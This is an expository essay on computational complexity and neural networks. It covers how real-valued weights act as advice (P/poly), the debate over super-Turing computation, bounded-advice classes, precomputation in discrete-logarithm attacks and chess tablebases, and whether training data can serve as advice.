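A unit reads the first bit of a stored number q by computing σ(4q − 2). For 55/64 this is σ(1.4375), which is 1. The network then deletes that bit by computing 4q − 3 (or 4q − 1 if the bit was 0). This leaves 7/16, the code for the bits 0, 1. The next reading is σ(−0.25), which is 0, and the network reads each remaining bit the same way.

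The code omits the digits 0 and 2 to leave gaps between numbers. These gaps are necessary because σ rises gradually, so no unit can separate two numbers that lie arbitrarily close together. A number whose first bit is 0 is at most 1/2, and a number whose first bit is 1 is at least 3/4, so σ can rise from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4.

For circuits, Siegelmann and Sontag use base 9 and the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. An 8 marks the start of a circuit, a 6 the start of a level of gates, and a 0 the start of a gate. The next two digits give the gate's type: 42 for AND, 44 for OR, 22 for NOT. After them comes one digit for each node in the level below, 4 if that node feeds the gate and 2 if it does not. Take the four-gate circuit that tells whether two bits differ. Wires in this code may join only neighbouring levels, so the circuit needs a fifth gate, an OR with a single input that passes a value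 up. Its code is

6 04444 04244 6 04442 02224 6 04244.

For example, the group 02224 encodes a NOT gate (22) that takes its input from the second gate of the level below, not the first (24).

The special weight is a real number whose base-9 digits are the codes of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, with an 8 before each. On an input of length n, the network loads the weight into a unit, deletes digits while counting the 8s, and copies the digits between the nth 8 and the next one. Copying reverses the digits, so each code is stored backwards in the weight. Sixteen units are enough for this retrieval. Another block of fewer than a thousand units, the same for every problem, then evaluates the copied circuit on the input. The network has to pass the codes of all the earlier circuits to reach Cₙ, which takes about n × s² steps if Cₙ has size s, so the number of steps is polynomial whenever s is.

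### Why infinitely many digits give no more than P/poly

A run of T steps can use only a limited number of each weight's bits. If we cut the weights off after some number of bits, each step multiplies the resulting error by at most a constant K, which depends on the number of units and the size of the weights, so after T steps the error has grown by a factor of at most about K^T. Siegelmann and Sontag show that the output bits stay correct if the final error is below 1/4, and about T log₂K bits per weight are enough to guarantee this. If K were 10, about 3,300 bits of each weight would be enough for a run of 1,000 steps.

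A polynomial-time run therefore depends on only polynomially many bits of the weights, and these bits are the same for all inputs of a given length. They are an advice string in the sense of Karp and Lipton. So the theorem shows the limits of real weights as well as their power. Siegelmann and Sontag also applied Karp and Lipton's collapse result to these networks, and concluded that even they are unlikely to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

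### The ladder between P and P/poly

A weight can have infinitely many digits without giving a network more power than an ordinary machine. The digits of π never end or repeat, but a short program can print any number of them, so an ordinary machine can imitate a network that has π as a weight. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) worked out how a network's power depends on the information in its weights. They measured that information with a version of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Their version counts the bits of seed that a fixed machine needs to print the first n digits of a weight in polynomial time. The count is constant for π and about n for digits chosen by tossing a coin.

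Under mild conditions on the function f, networks whose weights need f(n) seed bits solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves with about f(n) bits of advice. The advice for a longer input must begin with the advice for a shorter one. Slower-growing functions give smaller classes of problems, and infinitely many distinct classes lie between P and P/poly.

Balcázar and colleagues show that two neighbouring classes differ by taking a random sequence and spreading its bits thinly among zeros, so that the new sequence contains just the amount of information that the larger class allows. They then define a problem whose answers are those bits. If a network from the smaller class solved it, running that network would produce the random bits from a much shorter seed, which is impossible because the bits are random.

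| Weights | Problems solved in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| whole numbers | those of finite automata |
| fractions, or digits that a program can print in polynomial time | P |
| digits recoverable from about log n seed bits | P with logarithmic advice |
| digits that a program can print, however slowly | the decidable problems in P/poly |
| arbitrary real numbers | P/poly |

Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a general method for building such ladders from classes of functions that grow at different rates. They extend the result to networks whose weights change during the run, where the ladder again lies between P and P/poly. They also extend it to networks with rational weights and a coin whose probability of heads is a real number, where the ladder starts at BPP and stops at BPP with logarithmic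 advice. It stops there because learning k binary digits of the probability takes on the order of 4^k tosses, so a polynomial number of tosses reveals only about log n digits.

### Do these networks surpass Turing machines?

P/poly contains undecidable problems, so some real-weight networks solve problems that no program can. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, Siegelmann (1995) took this as a challenge to the Church–Turing thesis, understood as the claim that no device that could exist in nature is more powerful than a Turing machine. On UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation* page, she writes that the model can solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program ever stops.

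Siegelmann's case is stronger than the phrase "infinite precision" suggests. The network has a finite number of fixed parts, and its input and output are finite strings of bits. Nature may contain the constants it needs, because there is no evident reason why a mass or a resistance should be a computable number. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) gives the example of the planets, whose motion depends on the exact values of their masses and of the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. A run also never needs all the digits at once, because q steps depend on only about q bits. A system that learned its constants while computing, and had the qth bit ready by the qth step, would therefore be just as powerful. In chaotic systems, the digits of the starting conditions come to matter at the same rate. Siegelmann described one such system, the analog shift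 map, which is equivalent in power to the networks, and conjectured that it describes natural phenomena. One possible physical realisation is a particle bouncing among mirrors, with the advice encoded in the shape of one mirror.

The logician Martin Davis thought the claim misleading. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he observes that the networks are, in effect, computable functions of their weights. A real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so arbitrary real weights unsurprisingly yield arbitrary languages: "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." A network that solved the halting problem would only look up answers already written into its weight, as a machine with advice reads the answers to an undecidable problem from its advice. Davis also thought that talk of infinitely precise real numbers had nothing to do with physics as physicists practice it.

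I see no answer to this as an objection to *building* such a machine, and Costa and Leong accept it too. They treat the real weight as an oracle, a source of answers from outside the computation. They think the classification of networks is valuable, but deny that anyone could program the weights to exceed the Turing limit. They also show that the result depends on the choice of σ. If σ is the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), a polynomial-time run can make only logarithmically many useful queries to the weight.

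Davis added that computable real weights would give only computable languages, and that Siegelmann had not noted this. But she had published a version of this point with Balcázar and Gavaldà five years earlier. They showed that, in polynomial time, networks with computable weights solve exactly the decidable problems in P/poly, some of which lie outside P. Computable weights therefore can't let a network compute the uncomputable, but they can save time. For example, suppose no polynomial-time program can answer some decidable question about strings of ones. A slow program can still print the answers one by one as the digits of a weight, and a network with that weight can then answer quickly.

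Siegelmann's example of the planets amounts to a reply, since nobody had to program their masses. But if nobody chose the constant, nobody knows which problem the system solves. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, points out that we can observe only finitely many outputs of an alleged hypercomputer, so it would be hard to be sure it was one. The philosopher Toby Ord had already answered that this does not count against the possibility of such machines. Davis agreed, but thought it counted against their usefulness. *Deflating Hypercomputation*, a philosopher's post about his own paper on the subject, goes further by making it part of the meaning of "computation" that an observer can use the process to obtain the values they want. The philosopher thinks all recent proposals fail this condition.

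A later reply relies on learning rather than exact constants. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proved that networks whose weights and connections change over time have the same super-Turing power as networks with fixed real weights. But they don't constrain these changes, so Davis's objection applies to the changes instead. If a program chose them, an ordinary machine could run that program alongside the network and get the same answers, so any super-Turing power must come from uncomputable information in the changes themselves.

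Errors are a further obstacle for a physical device, because the size of error the networks tolerate shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, while the noise in a device usually has a fixed level. According to Siegelmann's own 2003 survey, some forms of continuous noise reduce the networks to finite automata, or even to machines whose output depends only on the last few symbols of the input. Slow measurement can also limit a device, even without errors. Whyman's *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log* (2016) finds that error-free classical systems can reach P/poly, but that one class of these systems reaches only P with logarithmic advice when the time for a measurement may depend on the quantity measured.

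### Precision as part of a network's size

Even with finitely many digits, very precise weights can make a network look much smaller than it is. Theorists usually measure a network's size by its number of units or connections. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) studies networks without feedback, built from the common unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that every yes-or-no function of n bits can be computed by such a network of size about 2^(n/2). Ordinary circuits need about 2ⁿ/n gates for almost every function, as Claude Shannon showed in 1949.

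The construction moves the function's table of answers into the weights. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 entries. The network splits the input into two halves of ten bits. For each of the 1,024 possible first halves, it has one constant whose 1,024 bits are the answers for every possible second half. It selects the constant for the given first half, then peels off bits until it reaches the answer for the given second half. Both stages take a number of units proportional to 1,024, whereas Shannon's formula gives about 52,000 gates. But the constants together contain all 1,048,576 bits of the table.

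He and Papakonstantinou therefore propose measuring a network by the total number of bits in its weights. By this measure the saving disappears, and for large n some functions need more than 2^(n−1)/n bits. They know of no learning algorithm that gives a trained network extra power through more precise weights, and they leave open whether one exists.

### Graders with 8-bit or 16-bit weights

A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, enough to store five digits of Siegelmann and Sontag's base-9 code. An 8-bit weight has 256, enough for two digits. The circuit that compares two bits takes 28 digits, so a grader would need six 16-bit weights or fourteen 8-bit weights to store this one circuit in that code.

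Whatever a grader stores must therefore be spread over many weights. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 halves the most they can hold, though how much of that space training fills has to be measured. If the grader returns the same verdicts after rounding, those verdicts did not depend on the discarded digits. A weight that encoded a list of circuits would lose most of the list when rounded.

Limited precision affects unit values too. A recurrent network of N units with b bits each has at most 2^(Nb) states, so it is a finite automaton. Even the equivalence between networks with rational weights and Turing machines no longer holds, because it requires unit values that gain digits during the run.

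The real-weight theorem gives no reason to expect a single finished grader to do more than an ordinary program could, because the grader's weights are a finite file that such a program could contain. Only a growing sequence of graders could get beyond P, and He and Papakonstantinou prove that uniform sequences of networks with rational weights, like uniform circuit families, stay within it. High precision does not change this, because the program that prints the networks must have time to write every digit. Whether a growing sequence can leave P therefore depends on how hard its weights are to produce.

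## The view that weights are the product of a longer but limited computation

The definition of P/poly allows any advice string, even one that contains the answers to an undecidable problem, but a network's weights are the output of a computer. In *On Bounded Advice Classes*, Marshall, Gyurik and Dunjko (2024) argue that ordinary advice classes are for this reason a poor model of machine learning. They accept that training takes much more computation than use, but they ask what a fast machine gains when its advice has to be written by a machine that is more powerful but still limited.

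On this view, a grader may return verdicts that it could not work out in the time it has to answer. But if its weights come only from computation, it cannot solve a problem that the machine that trained it could not solve.

### How bounded advice works

Marshall and colleagues define a class P/poly^B, where B is a class of problems that sets the strength of the preparation. A problem belongs to P/poly^B if two machines can solve it together as follows.

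1. The preparing machine receives a string of n ones and nothing else. In polynomial time it writes the advice string aₙ. Along the way it may consult an oracle for some fixed problem in B, which answers each question in a single step.
2. The answering machine receives an input x of length n together with aₙ. It has no oracle, and it must give the right answer in polynomial time.

The preparing machine gets n as a string of n ones because its time limit depends on the length of its input. In binary, n has only about log n digits, and a machine limited to a number of steps polynomial in log n could not write out n bits.

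An ordinary program with an oracle prepares the string because, if a stronger machine wrote it directly, it could be unclear which output was the advice. An exponential-time machine can leave an exponentially long tape without marking which part is the advice, and a machine that guesses has a different tape for every guess. The oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, which the program assembles into one string of the right length. The drawback is that the preparing machine can combine many answers, so it may be stronger than B itself. If B is NP, for example, the preparing machine can make a series of NP queries in which each depends on the earlier answers.

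Under this definition, every problem in P/poly^B is also in P^B, the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with an oracle from B. This is because a machine with both the input x and the oracle could count the symbols in x, prepare aₙ and then use it. Preparing the advice in advance saves time once the input arrives, but it doesn't solve any problem that the preparing machine couldn't have solved if given the input.

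### Advice as a list of answers about numbers

The central theorem of Marshall and colleagues describes exactly how much of P^B remains when the hard work has to come first. It uses *unary* problems, in which every string with the answer yes consists only of ones. Such a string has no content apart from its length, so a unary problem is in effect a yes-or-no question about whole numbers, such as "Is k prime?" If Un(P^B) stands for the unary problems in P^B, the theorem is

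P/poly^B = P^(Un(P^B)).

Advice from a preparing machine with an oracle in B gives exactly as much computational power as instant answers to a question about whole numbers that the same machine could have answered.

To prove this, suppose first that a machine M solves a problem with the help of an oracle for a unary problem U. If M takes at most p(n) steps on inputs of length n, it can't write a question longer than p(n) ones, so there are at most p(n) questions it can ask. The preparing machine can answer them all in advance and write the answers in order as the advice string. M then reads the kth bit of the advice instead of asking the oracle about the string of k ones. *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies* (2026) uses a similar preparation stage for unary problems in NP to show that a machine can ask all its questions at once instead of one after another. Preparing the answers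 this way would not work for an oracle that accepts arbitrary strings, because there are 2^k possible questions of length k.

For the other direction, suppose a preparing machine writes aₙ for each n. We can turn the bits of all these strings into a single unary problem. The pair (n, m), which stands for the mth bit of aₙ, becomes the number

k = (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 + m.

The pair (3, 2) becomes 17, for instance, and no other pair does. The answer for k ones is yes if the bit in question is 1. This problem is in P^B, because a machine can recover n and m from k, run the preparation for n and look at bit m. A machine with an oracle for this problem can therefore ask for each bit of aₙ in turn and then proceed as the answering machine would. (Marshall and colleagues use p(n) + m ones instead, which can confuse two pairs. If p(n) is n², the eighth bit for n = 3 and the first bit for n = 4 both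 become 17.)

### When preparation helps

By this theorem, advice from B helps a polynomial-time machine exactly when P^B contains a unary problem that lies outside P. Theorists check this by translating between unary and binary. A number with d binary digits takes about 2^d ones to write in unary, so a program that takes k^c steps on k ones takes about 2^(cd) steps in terms of d. The unary problems in P therefore correspond to the binary problems solvable in 2^(O(d)) steps, a class called E. The class EXP is larger because it also allows 2^(d²), 2^(d³) and so on.

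If the preparation may take exponential time, it certainly helps, because P ≠ P/poly^EXP. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that a machine can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. In particular, some problem is solvable in 2^(d³) steps but not in 2^(d²). Its unary version cannot be in P, because the binary version would then take only 2^(cd) steps. But a machine can solve the unary version for k ones in about 2^((log k)³) steps, which is far less than exponential in k. The preparation can therefore be provably useful with far less than exponential time, as long as its running time grows faster than every polynomial.

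An exponential-time preparing machine can also find good advice whenever the advice exists and the right answers take at most exponential time to compute. It tries each string of the allowed length on all 2ⁿ inputs and keeps the first that always gives the right answer. Marshall and colleagues restate a better method for any problem A in P/poly, a result of Nader Bshouty and colleagues that Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe improved. A randomised polynomial-time machine that never errs can write the advice for A if it has an oracle for NP-style searches in which each check may consult A.

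For weaker preparing machines, usefulness depends on unproved statements. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Marshall and colleagues state two equivalences:

- P ≠ P/poly^PSPACE if and only if EXPSPACE ≠ EXP.
- P ≠ P/poly^NP if and only if EXP^NP ≠ EXP.

Marshall and colleagues define EXP in its modern sense, and under that definition only half of each statement follows from their argument. Both statements rest on a theorem about unary and other sparse problems, which Hartmanis, Immerman and Sewelson (1985) prove in full in *Sparse Sets in NP-P*. Their "EXPTIME" means time 2^(cn), now called E, and they point out that the method requires c to multiply n in the exponent. The exact conditions are therefore that E differs from ESPACE, which has the same bound on memory instead of time, and that E differs from E^NP.

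The difference matters when translating between unary and binary. If EXP equalled EXPSPACE, a unary problem in PSPACE might still take 2^((log k)²) steps, which is more than any polynomial in k, so the advice might still be useful. But if EXP and EXPSPACE differ, a standard argument, which pads inputs with filler symbols, shows that E and ESPACE differ too, and PSPACE advice helps. The same holds for NP.

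Nobody can yet prove that NP advice helps, because such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, the preparing machine could compute its oracle's answers itself. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough. Hartmanis and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP but E equals NE, the counterpart of E for machines that guess, then every unary problem in NP is already in P. Answering an NP question in advance would then not help if the question depended only on the input's length. Satisfiability would still be hard, but only because there are so many formulas of each length.

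### Training that takes polynomial time

The case closest to training is the one in which the preparing machine has no unusual powers. If B is P, the oracle answers only questions that a polynomial-time program could answer itself, so P^P is just P. The theorem then gives

P/poly^P = P^(Un(P)) = P.

Long training is not enough to take a grader beyond P. Suppose training starts from only the input length n, takes n⁶ steps, and produces weights that let a grader answer in n² steps. A program that trains the grader and then runs it takes about n⁶ + n² steps, which is still polynomial. If training starts from random weights, the program is randomised, so the comparison is with BPP instead of P. The argument does not cover advice drawn from labelled examples, because the labels may come from outside the computation.

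This is a serious objection to treating weights as a source of extra power, but it works only because n⁶ and n² both count as polynomial time. For n = 1,000, training takes 10¹⁸ steps and answering takes a million. At a billion steps a second, training takes nearly 32 years and each answer takes a thousandth of a second. A program that combined the two would take nearly 32 years to answer each question.

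Polynomial-time preparation provably helps when the answering machine has a fixed time limit rather than any polynomial amount of time. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is a unary problem that a program can solve in about n⁶ steps but that no program can solve in n². With one bit of advice for each n, as in the undecidable example, a machine can solve it in about n steps. Whether trained weights add anything to an ordinary program therefore depends on whether the program has any polynomial amount of time or only as much as the grader takes. The second comparison is the relevant one for a grader that people consult thousands of times a day. Theory offers few exact figures for how much time such preparation saves in machine learning, but cryptographers and chess programmers have measured the savings in their own fields.

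### A week of work on one prime

Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a public line. They openly choose a prime p and a number g. One picks a secret exponent a and sends the remainder of g^a on division by p, and the other does the same with a secret exponent b. Each can then compute the shared key, which is the remainder of g^(ab) on division by p. For example, with p = 23 and g = 5, the secret exponents 6 and 15 give the messages 8 and 19 and the shared key 2. An eavesdropper who could recover 6 from 8 could compute the key. Recovering the exponent is called the *discrete logarithm* problem, and solving it is very slow for well-chosen large primes.

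The best known method, the number field sieve, has four stages. The first three depend only on the prime and produce a database of logarithms, which the fourth uses to compute the logarithm of any particular message. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) describe running the method in 2015 on the two most common 512-bit primes. The first three stages took seven days for each prime on a cluster with thousands of processor cores. Each logarithm then took a median of 70 seconds.

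The savings grow with the size of the prime. The table uses Adrian and colleagues' figures for the computing time of the two main preparatory stages and the final stage. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.

| Size of prime | Work done once | Work for each logarithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 3.6 core-years | 10 core-minutes | about 190,000 |
| 768 bits | 4,920 core-years | 43 core-hours | about 1 million |
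| 1,024 bits | about 6.1 million core-years | 30 core-days | about 74 million |

The last row is an extrapolation, which Adrian and colleagues warn could be off by a factor of ten. The ratio is also the number of logarithms at which the preparation accounts for half the total computation. An attacker who wanted only one logarithm would gain nothing by separating the stages.

The preparation was worthwhile because so many servers shared a prime. Of the popular websites that still accepted 512-bit primes in 2015, 82 per cent used the same one. Adrian and colleagues estimate that about $13 million would buy special hardware that could do the preparation for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. Preparing a single prime of that size would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to about two thirds of the virtual private networks they surveyed. They argue that leaked documents about the US National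 Security Agency are consistent with such an attack, though the agency may have used other means.

Aaronson's 2015 blog post *NSA in P/poly* likens the database to an advice string, since one hard computation makes exponentially many inputs easy to solve. The database for a 512-bit prime was 2.5 gigabytes. Strictly speaking, the database depends on the prime and not just on the input length, but where a standard fixes one prime for each key size, the input length determines the prime.

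Aaronson also notes that the fit is loose, because both the size of the database and the time for each logarithm grow faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than an exponential. If L is the natural logarithm of p, the preparation takes about e^(1.923 × L^(1/3) × (log L)^(2/3)) steps. A reader of the post pointed out that the running time of the final stage has the same form, with 1.232 in place of 1.923, and Aaronson agreed. A single program that carried out both stages would still have a running time of that form. So a complexity class that allowed all such running times would hide the benefit of preparation, just as P does.

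### Trading stored bits for running time

The number field sieve exploits special properties of whole numbers. Many systems now use elliptic curves instead, and the best attacks on the standard curves are *generic*, which means that they use only the group's basic operation to combine its elements. In *The Discrete Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2018) found the exact tradeoff between stored advice and running time for generic attacks.

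Let N be the number of elements in the group, S the number of bits of advice, T the number of steps after the problem arrives, and ε the probability of success. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan prove that, up to factors of about log N,

S × T² ≥ εN.

So to halve the running time, an attacker needs at least four times the advice. They also prove that W × T + T² must be at least about εN, where W is the number of preparation steps.

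An algorithm older than these bounds shows that the first of them cannot be improved by much. It walks through the group, using a fixed hash function to get a number r from each element h and then moving to h × g^r. The next element depends only on the current one, so two walks that reach the same element follow the same path from then on.

Suppose the group has about a million elements. In preparation, the attacker starts 100 walks from elements whose logarithms are known, follows each for 100 steps, and stores the last element of each with its logarithm. These walks cover about 10,000 elements, or one in a hundred. When a new element g^x arrives, the attacker starts a walk there. After about 100 steps it is likely to land on a covered element, and at most 100 more steps bring it to a stored element. The logarithm stored there is x plus all the numbers r added along the way, so subtracting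 them gives x. Without advice, a generic attack would need about 1,000 steps, the square root of a million. Rotem and Segev (2022), in *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff*, later gave a fully constructive algorithm with the best possible tradeoff between the length of the advice and the running time of the attack.

The lower bound on S and T comes from a compression argument. If an attacker could succeed with too little advice and too few steps, one could use the attack to describe a random labelling of the group in fewer bits than the labelling contains, which is impossible.

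For a 256-bit elliptic curve, advice can reduce the work of computing a discrete logarithm from 2^128 steps to about 2^86. But preparing the advice would take about 2^171 steps, so it would save work overall only after about 2^43 logarithms, or several trillion.

These bounds also show how much ordinary advice and bounded advice can differ. A trillion 16-bit weights hold about 2^44 bits. By the first bound, no choice of weights, however anyone obtained them, would let a network that size reliably find 256-bit logarithms by generic means in fewer than about 2^106 steps. Strings that come close to this limit exist, and they would be a large improvement on the 2^128 steps needed without advice. But by the second bound, such a string takes about 2^150 steps to prepare. If the preparation had to finish within 2^100 steps, T would stay close to 2^128 and the advice would barely help. A modeller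 who counted only the weights would therefore credit the network with a speed-up that no feasible training of this kind could produce.

### Chess endgames worked out in advance

A chess *tablebase* contains the result of perfect play for every position in some class of endgames. A program builds it backwards from the checkmates. It marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to endgames with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first.

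In 2018 volunteers completed a free set of tables for all chess positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that the work took five months and that one of the two machines ran 384 threads with more than a terabyte of memory. The tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

Tables for some eight-piece endgames followed in February 2026. Lichess' *Op1* describes how the free chess site put 63 tebibytes of them online (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). They cover about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. To look up a position, the server computes its place in the table, finds the right compressed block by binary search and unpacks just enough of it to read one value. A table gives values only for the winning side,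 so the server first guesses who is winning. It needs a second lookup if the guess is wrong or the position is a draw.

The table has an entry for every position, which makes the lookup fast but the table enormous. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, about ninety times as many as with seven. At 0.35 bits each, they would take about 1,650 terabytes, and Lichess does not expect complete eight-piece tables any time soon. Advice that grows this way is not polynomial. Marshall and colleagues mention a variant of their classes with exponential-time preparation, but do not study it. The seven-piece tables alone are about nine times the size of a trillion 16-bit weights, so a chess network that plays well without search cannot contain them in their present form.

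The benefit of a table also depends on what the program could have worked out without it. Ajedrecista (2026) told a computer-chess forum about the new release in *Tablebase suggestion*, and another member, Jouni, posted a test of six-piece tables with Stockfish, a leading chess program. Across 50,000 fast games, the version with the tables scored 1.26 rating points higher, with a margin of error of 1.46. Searching during the game seems to have made up for nearly everything the tables could add. A third member offered the further explanation that Stockfish relies on a neural network whose training data already included tablebase results.

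## The view that the training data are the advice

On the view that the training data are the advice, whatever a trained model has beyond an ordinary algorithm comes from its examples. Stockfish's training data included tablebase results, in the form of examples that each paired a position with its value. A program had computed those values, but training data also contain measurements and human judgements, which no program could derive from the input length alone.

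Much of the theory behind this view comes from quantum computing, where researchers wanted to know whether an ordinary computer with enough data could replace a quantum one.

### Learning a quantum process from its results

BQP is the class of decision problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Theorists generally think it is larger than BPP, the corresponding class for ordinary randomised computers. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020) showed in *Power of data in quantum machine learning* that a learner on an ordinary computer can nevertheless predict some quantum processes that seem hard to simulate.

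Huang and colleagues' motivating example encodes p numbers x₁, ..., xₚ, whose squares add up to 1, in a quantum state. A quantum circuit transforms the state, and a measurement gives a result whose average is f(x). They prove that if an efficient classical program could compute f(x) to within 0.15 for every such circuit, BPP would equal BQP. For any one circuit, though, f(x) is just a sum of terms Bₖₗxₖxₗ, where the p² coefficients Bₖₗ depend on the circuit but not on x.

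With p = 2, the formula is f(x) = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂². Suppose the process gives 0.6 on the input (1, 0), −0.6 on (0, 1) and 0.6 on (0.6, 0.8). The first two results give a = 0.6 and c = −0.6, and the third then gives b = 1.6. For the new input (0.8, 0.6), the learner predicts 0.384 + 0.768 − 0.216 = 0.936 without simulating the circuit. In general, a number of examples proportional to p²/ε² is enough to reduce the average error to ε. The coefficients are the same for every input, as an advice string must be, and the learner gets them from the data instead of computing them.

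The example proves less than it may seem to, because the hardness result is about a program that must handle every circuit, while the learner faces only one. To get a hardness result that fits the learner's task, Huang and colleagues assume in an appendix that some sequence of circuits, one for each size, has results that are hard to predict classically. This assumption does not obviously follow from BPP ≠ BQP. The method also needs a lot of data when p is large. A full description of 30 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, has p of about a billion, so the learner would need more than 10¹⁸ examples.

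Huang and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 30 qubits. They took pictures of shirts and dresses, reduced each to a few numbers, and labelled them with the results of a quantum circuit. Classical learning methods competed well with quantum ones and sometimes beat them. A quantum method led by a wide margin, more than 20 per cent at the largest sizes, only when the researchers engineered the labels to favour it, and more training data reduced that lead. But classical computers simulated all the circuits, so they could compute every label. The case that data can supply what computation cannot therefore depends on the theory, not on these experiments.

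### Sampling advice and ordinary advice

Huang and colleagues defined the class BPP/samp to describe the power of data in general terms. An efficient randomised program, the sampler, receives only the input length n and draws inputs of that length. Each input comes with its correct answer. A second program, the learner, receives these labelled examples and a new input, which it has to answer.

| | P/poly | BPP/samp |
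|---|---|---|
| What comes with the input | a string aₙ of polynomial length | polynomially many labelled examples |
| Where it comes from | the definition does not specify | the sampler draws the inputs, and each label is the right answer |
| What it may depend on | n | n and the luck of the draw |
| The machine that uses it | a polynomial-time program | a randomised polynomial-time program |
| What counts as success | the right answer on every input | on every input, the right answer with probability at least 2/3 |

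The definition of BPP/samp does not separate training from use, so the learner has only polynomial time for both together. Marshall and colleagues point out that the last line of the table could mean either that most training sets work for all inputs, or only that, for each input, a randomly drawn training set is likely to work. A majority vote over several training sets turns the second condition into the first, so both readings define the same class.

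Like P/poly, BPP/samp contains undecidable problems. Huang and colleagues build one from an easy question and an undecidable sequence of bits, one for each input length. Suppose the easy question is whether a string contains an even number of ones. The right answer is the answer to that question if the bit for the string's length is 1, and the opposite if it is 0. No program can solve this problem, because a program that did could also be used to compute the bits. But a learner that receives the string 1011 with the label "yes" can count three ones, infer that the bit for length 4 is 0, and answer correctly for all sixteen strings of that length.

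BPP/samp is contained in P/poly, by the same argument as Adleman's theorem. Here the advice string that works for every input of a given length contains 18n training sets as well as random bits. Huang and colleagues left open whether P/poly is also contained in BPP/samp, which would mean that examples could always replace a chosen advice string.

### Information in the choice of inputs

*On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) shows that labelled examples are exactly as powerful as the advice in P/poly if the input distribution can be chosen freely for each input length. Examples are strictly weaker if the distributions are fixed in advance or must have an efficient sampler.

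Pérez-Guijarro shows that examples can be as powerful as any advice string by encoding the string in the distribution of inputs. If the string has q bits, only the first q inputs of length n, in numerical order, can occur. Each has probability p₀ if the matching bit is 0, and 2p₀ if it is 1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so p₀ is 1/(q + w), where w is the number of ones in the string. For the string 0110, the four probabilities are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

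The learner counts how often each input occurs in the training set. A count close to the largest one means that the bit is 1, and a count close to the smallest means that it is 0. (The string must contain both a 0 and a 1 for this to work, which two extra bits can guarantee.) The learner recovers the whole string if every observed frequency is within p₀/10 of the true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, N examples fail to achieve this for a given input with probability at most 2e^(−2N(p₀/10)²). To keep the total risk of failure below 1/3, the risk for each of the q inputs should be at most 1/(3q), which gives

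N = (50/p₀²) × ln(6q) ≤ 200q² × ln(6q) ≤ 1200q³.

For 0110, the first expression comes to about 5,720 examples. Since N is polynomial in q, the learner has time to recover the advice string and then run the original P/poly machine with it.

The learner uses none of the labels. Pérez-Guijarro stresses that the power comes from encoding the advice in the distribution of the inputs, not from the labelled pairs themselves. In a simpler code, each input consists of a number i followed by the ith bit of the advice string, and all q of these inputs are equally likely. About q × ln(3q) examples then include all of them with probability at least 2/3, so ten are enough for the string 0110. The learner can read the advice directly from these inputs. Similarly, all the information in the unlabelled text used to train language models lies in which texts occur.

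The trick fails if the distribution is not allowed to depend on the advice. Suppose the problem is to recognise one marked string of each length n. Ordinary advice makes this easy, because the advice can be the marked string. Now let x and y be the two strings of length n that the distribution is least likely to draw. Their combined probability is at most 2/2ⁿ, so a training set of polynomial size almost never contains either. Without them, every label is "no" whether the marked string is x or y, so the learner cannot determine which one is marked. For strings of 100 bits, even a trillion examples would include x or y with probability below one in 10¹⁷.

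To construct a single problem on which every learner fails, Pérez-Guijarro lists every combination of learner and polynomial training-set size, and for each one marks a string at a new length so that the learner fails there. The list can also include every efficient sampler, because samplers are programs, which can be numbered. BPP/samp is therefore strictly smaller than P/poly.

A learner that always answered "no" would still be wrong about only one string in 2ⁿ. In *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, Gyurik and Dunjko (2023) study a version of the class that fits trained models better, because the learner may fail on a fraction ε of inputs, measured under the same distribution that supplies the examples. The learner must run in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Ordinary advice, with the same allowance for error, still solves every problem in this class. But the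 marked string no longer proves that ordinary advice is stronger, because the learner may now miss one very rare input.

### Labels from another program

Whether a grader's labels add anything depends on their source. Pérez-Guijarro, Pagès-Zamora and Fonollosa (2023) prove in *Relation between quantum advantage in supervised learning and quantum computational advantage* that if another program efficiently generates both the questions and the verdicts, the labels add nothing to what ordinary programs can compute. This is because a single program can generate the training set, train the learner on it and then answer the question.

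This holds even if the verdicts are hard to compute, because the generator may choose an answer first and build the problem from it. For example, no efficient classical method is known for factoring large numbers, but it is easy to choose primes and multiply them.

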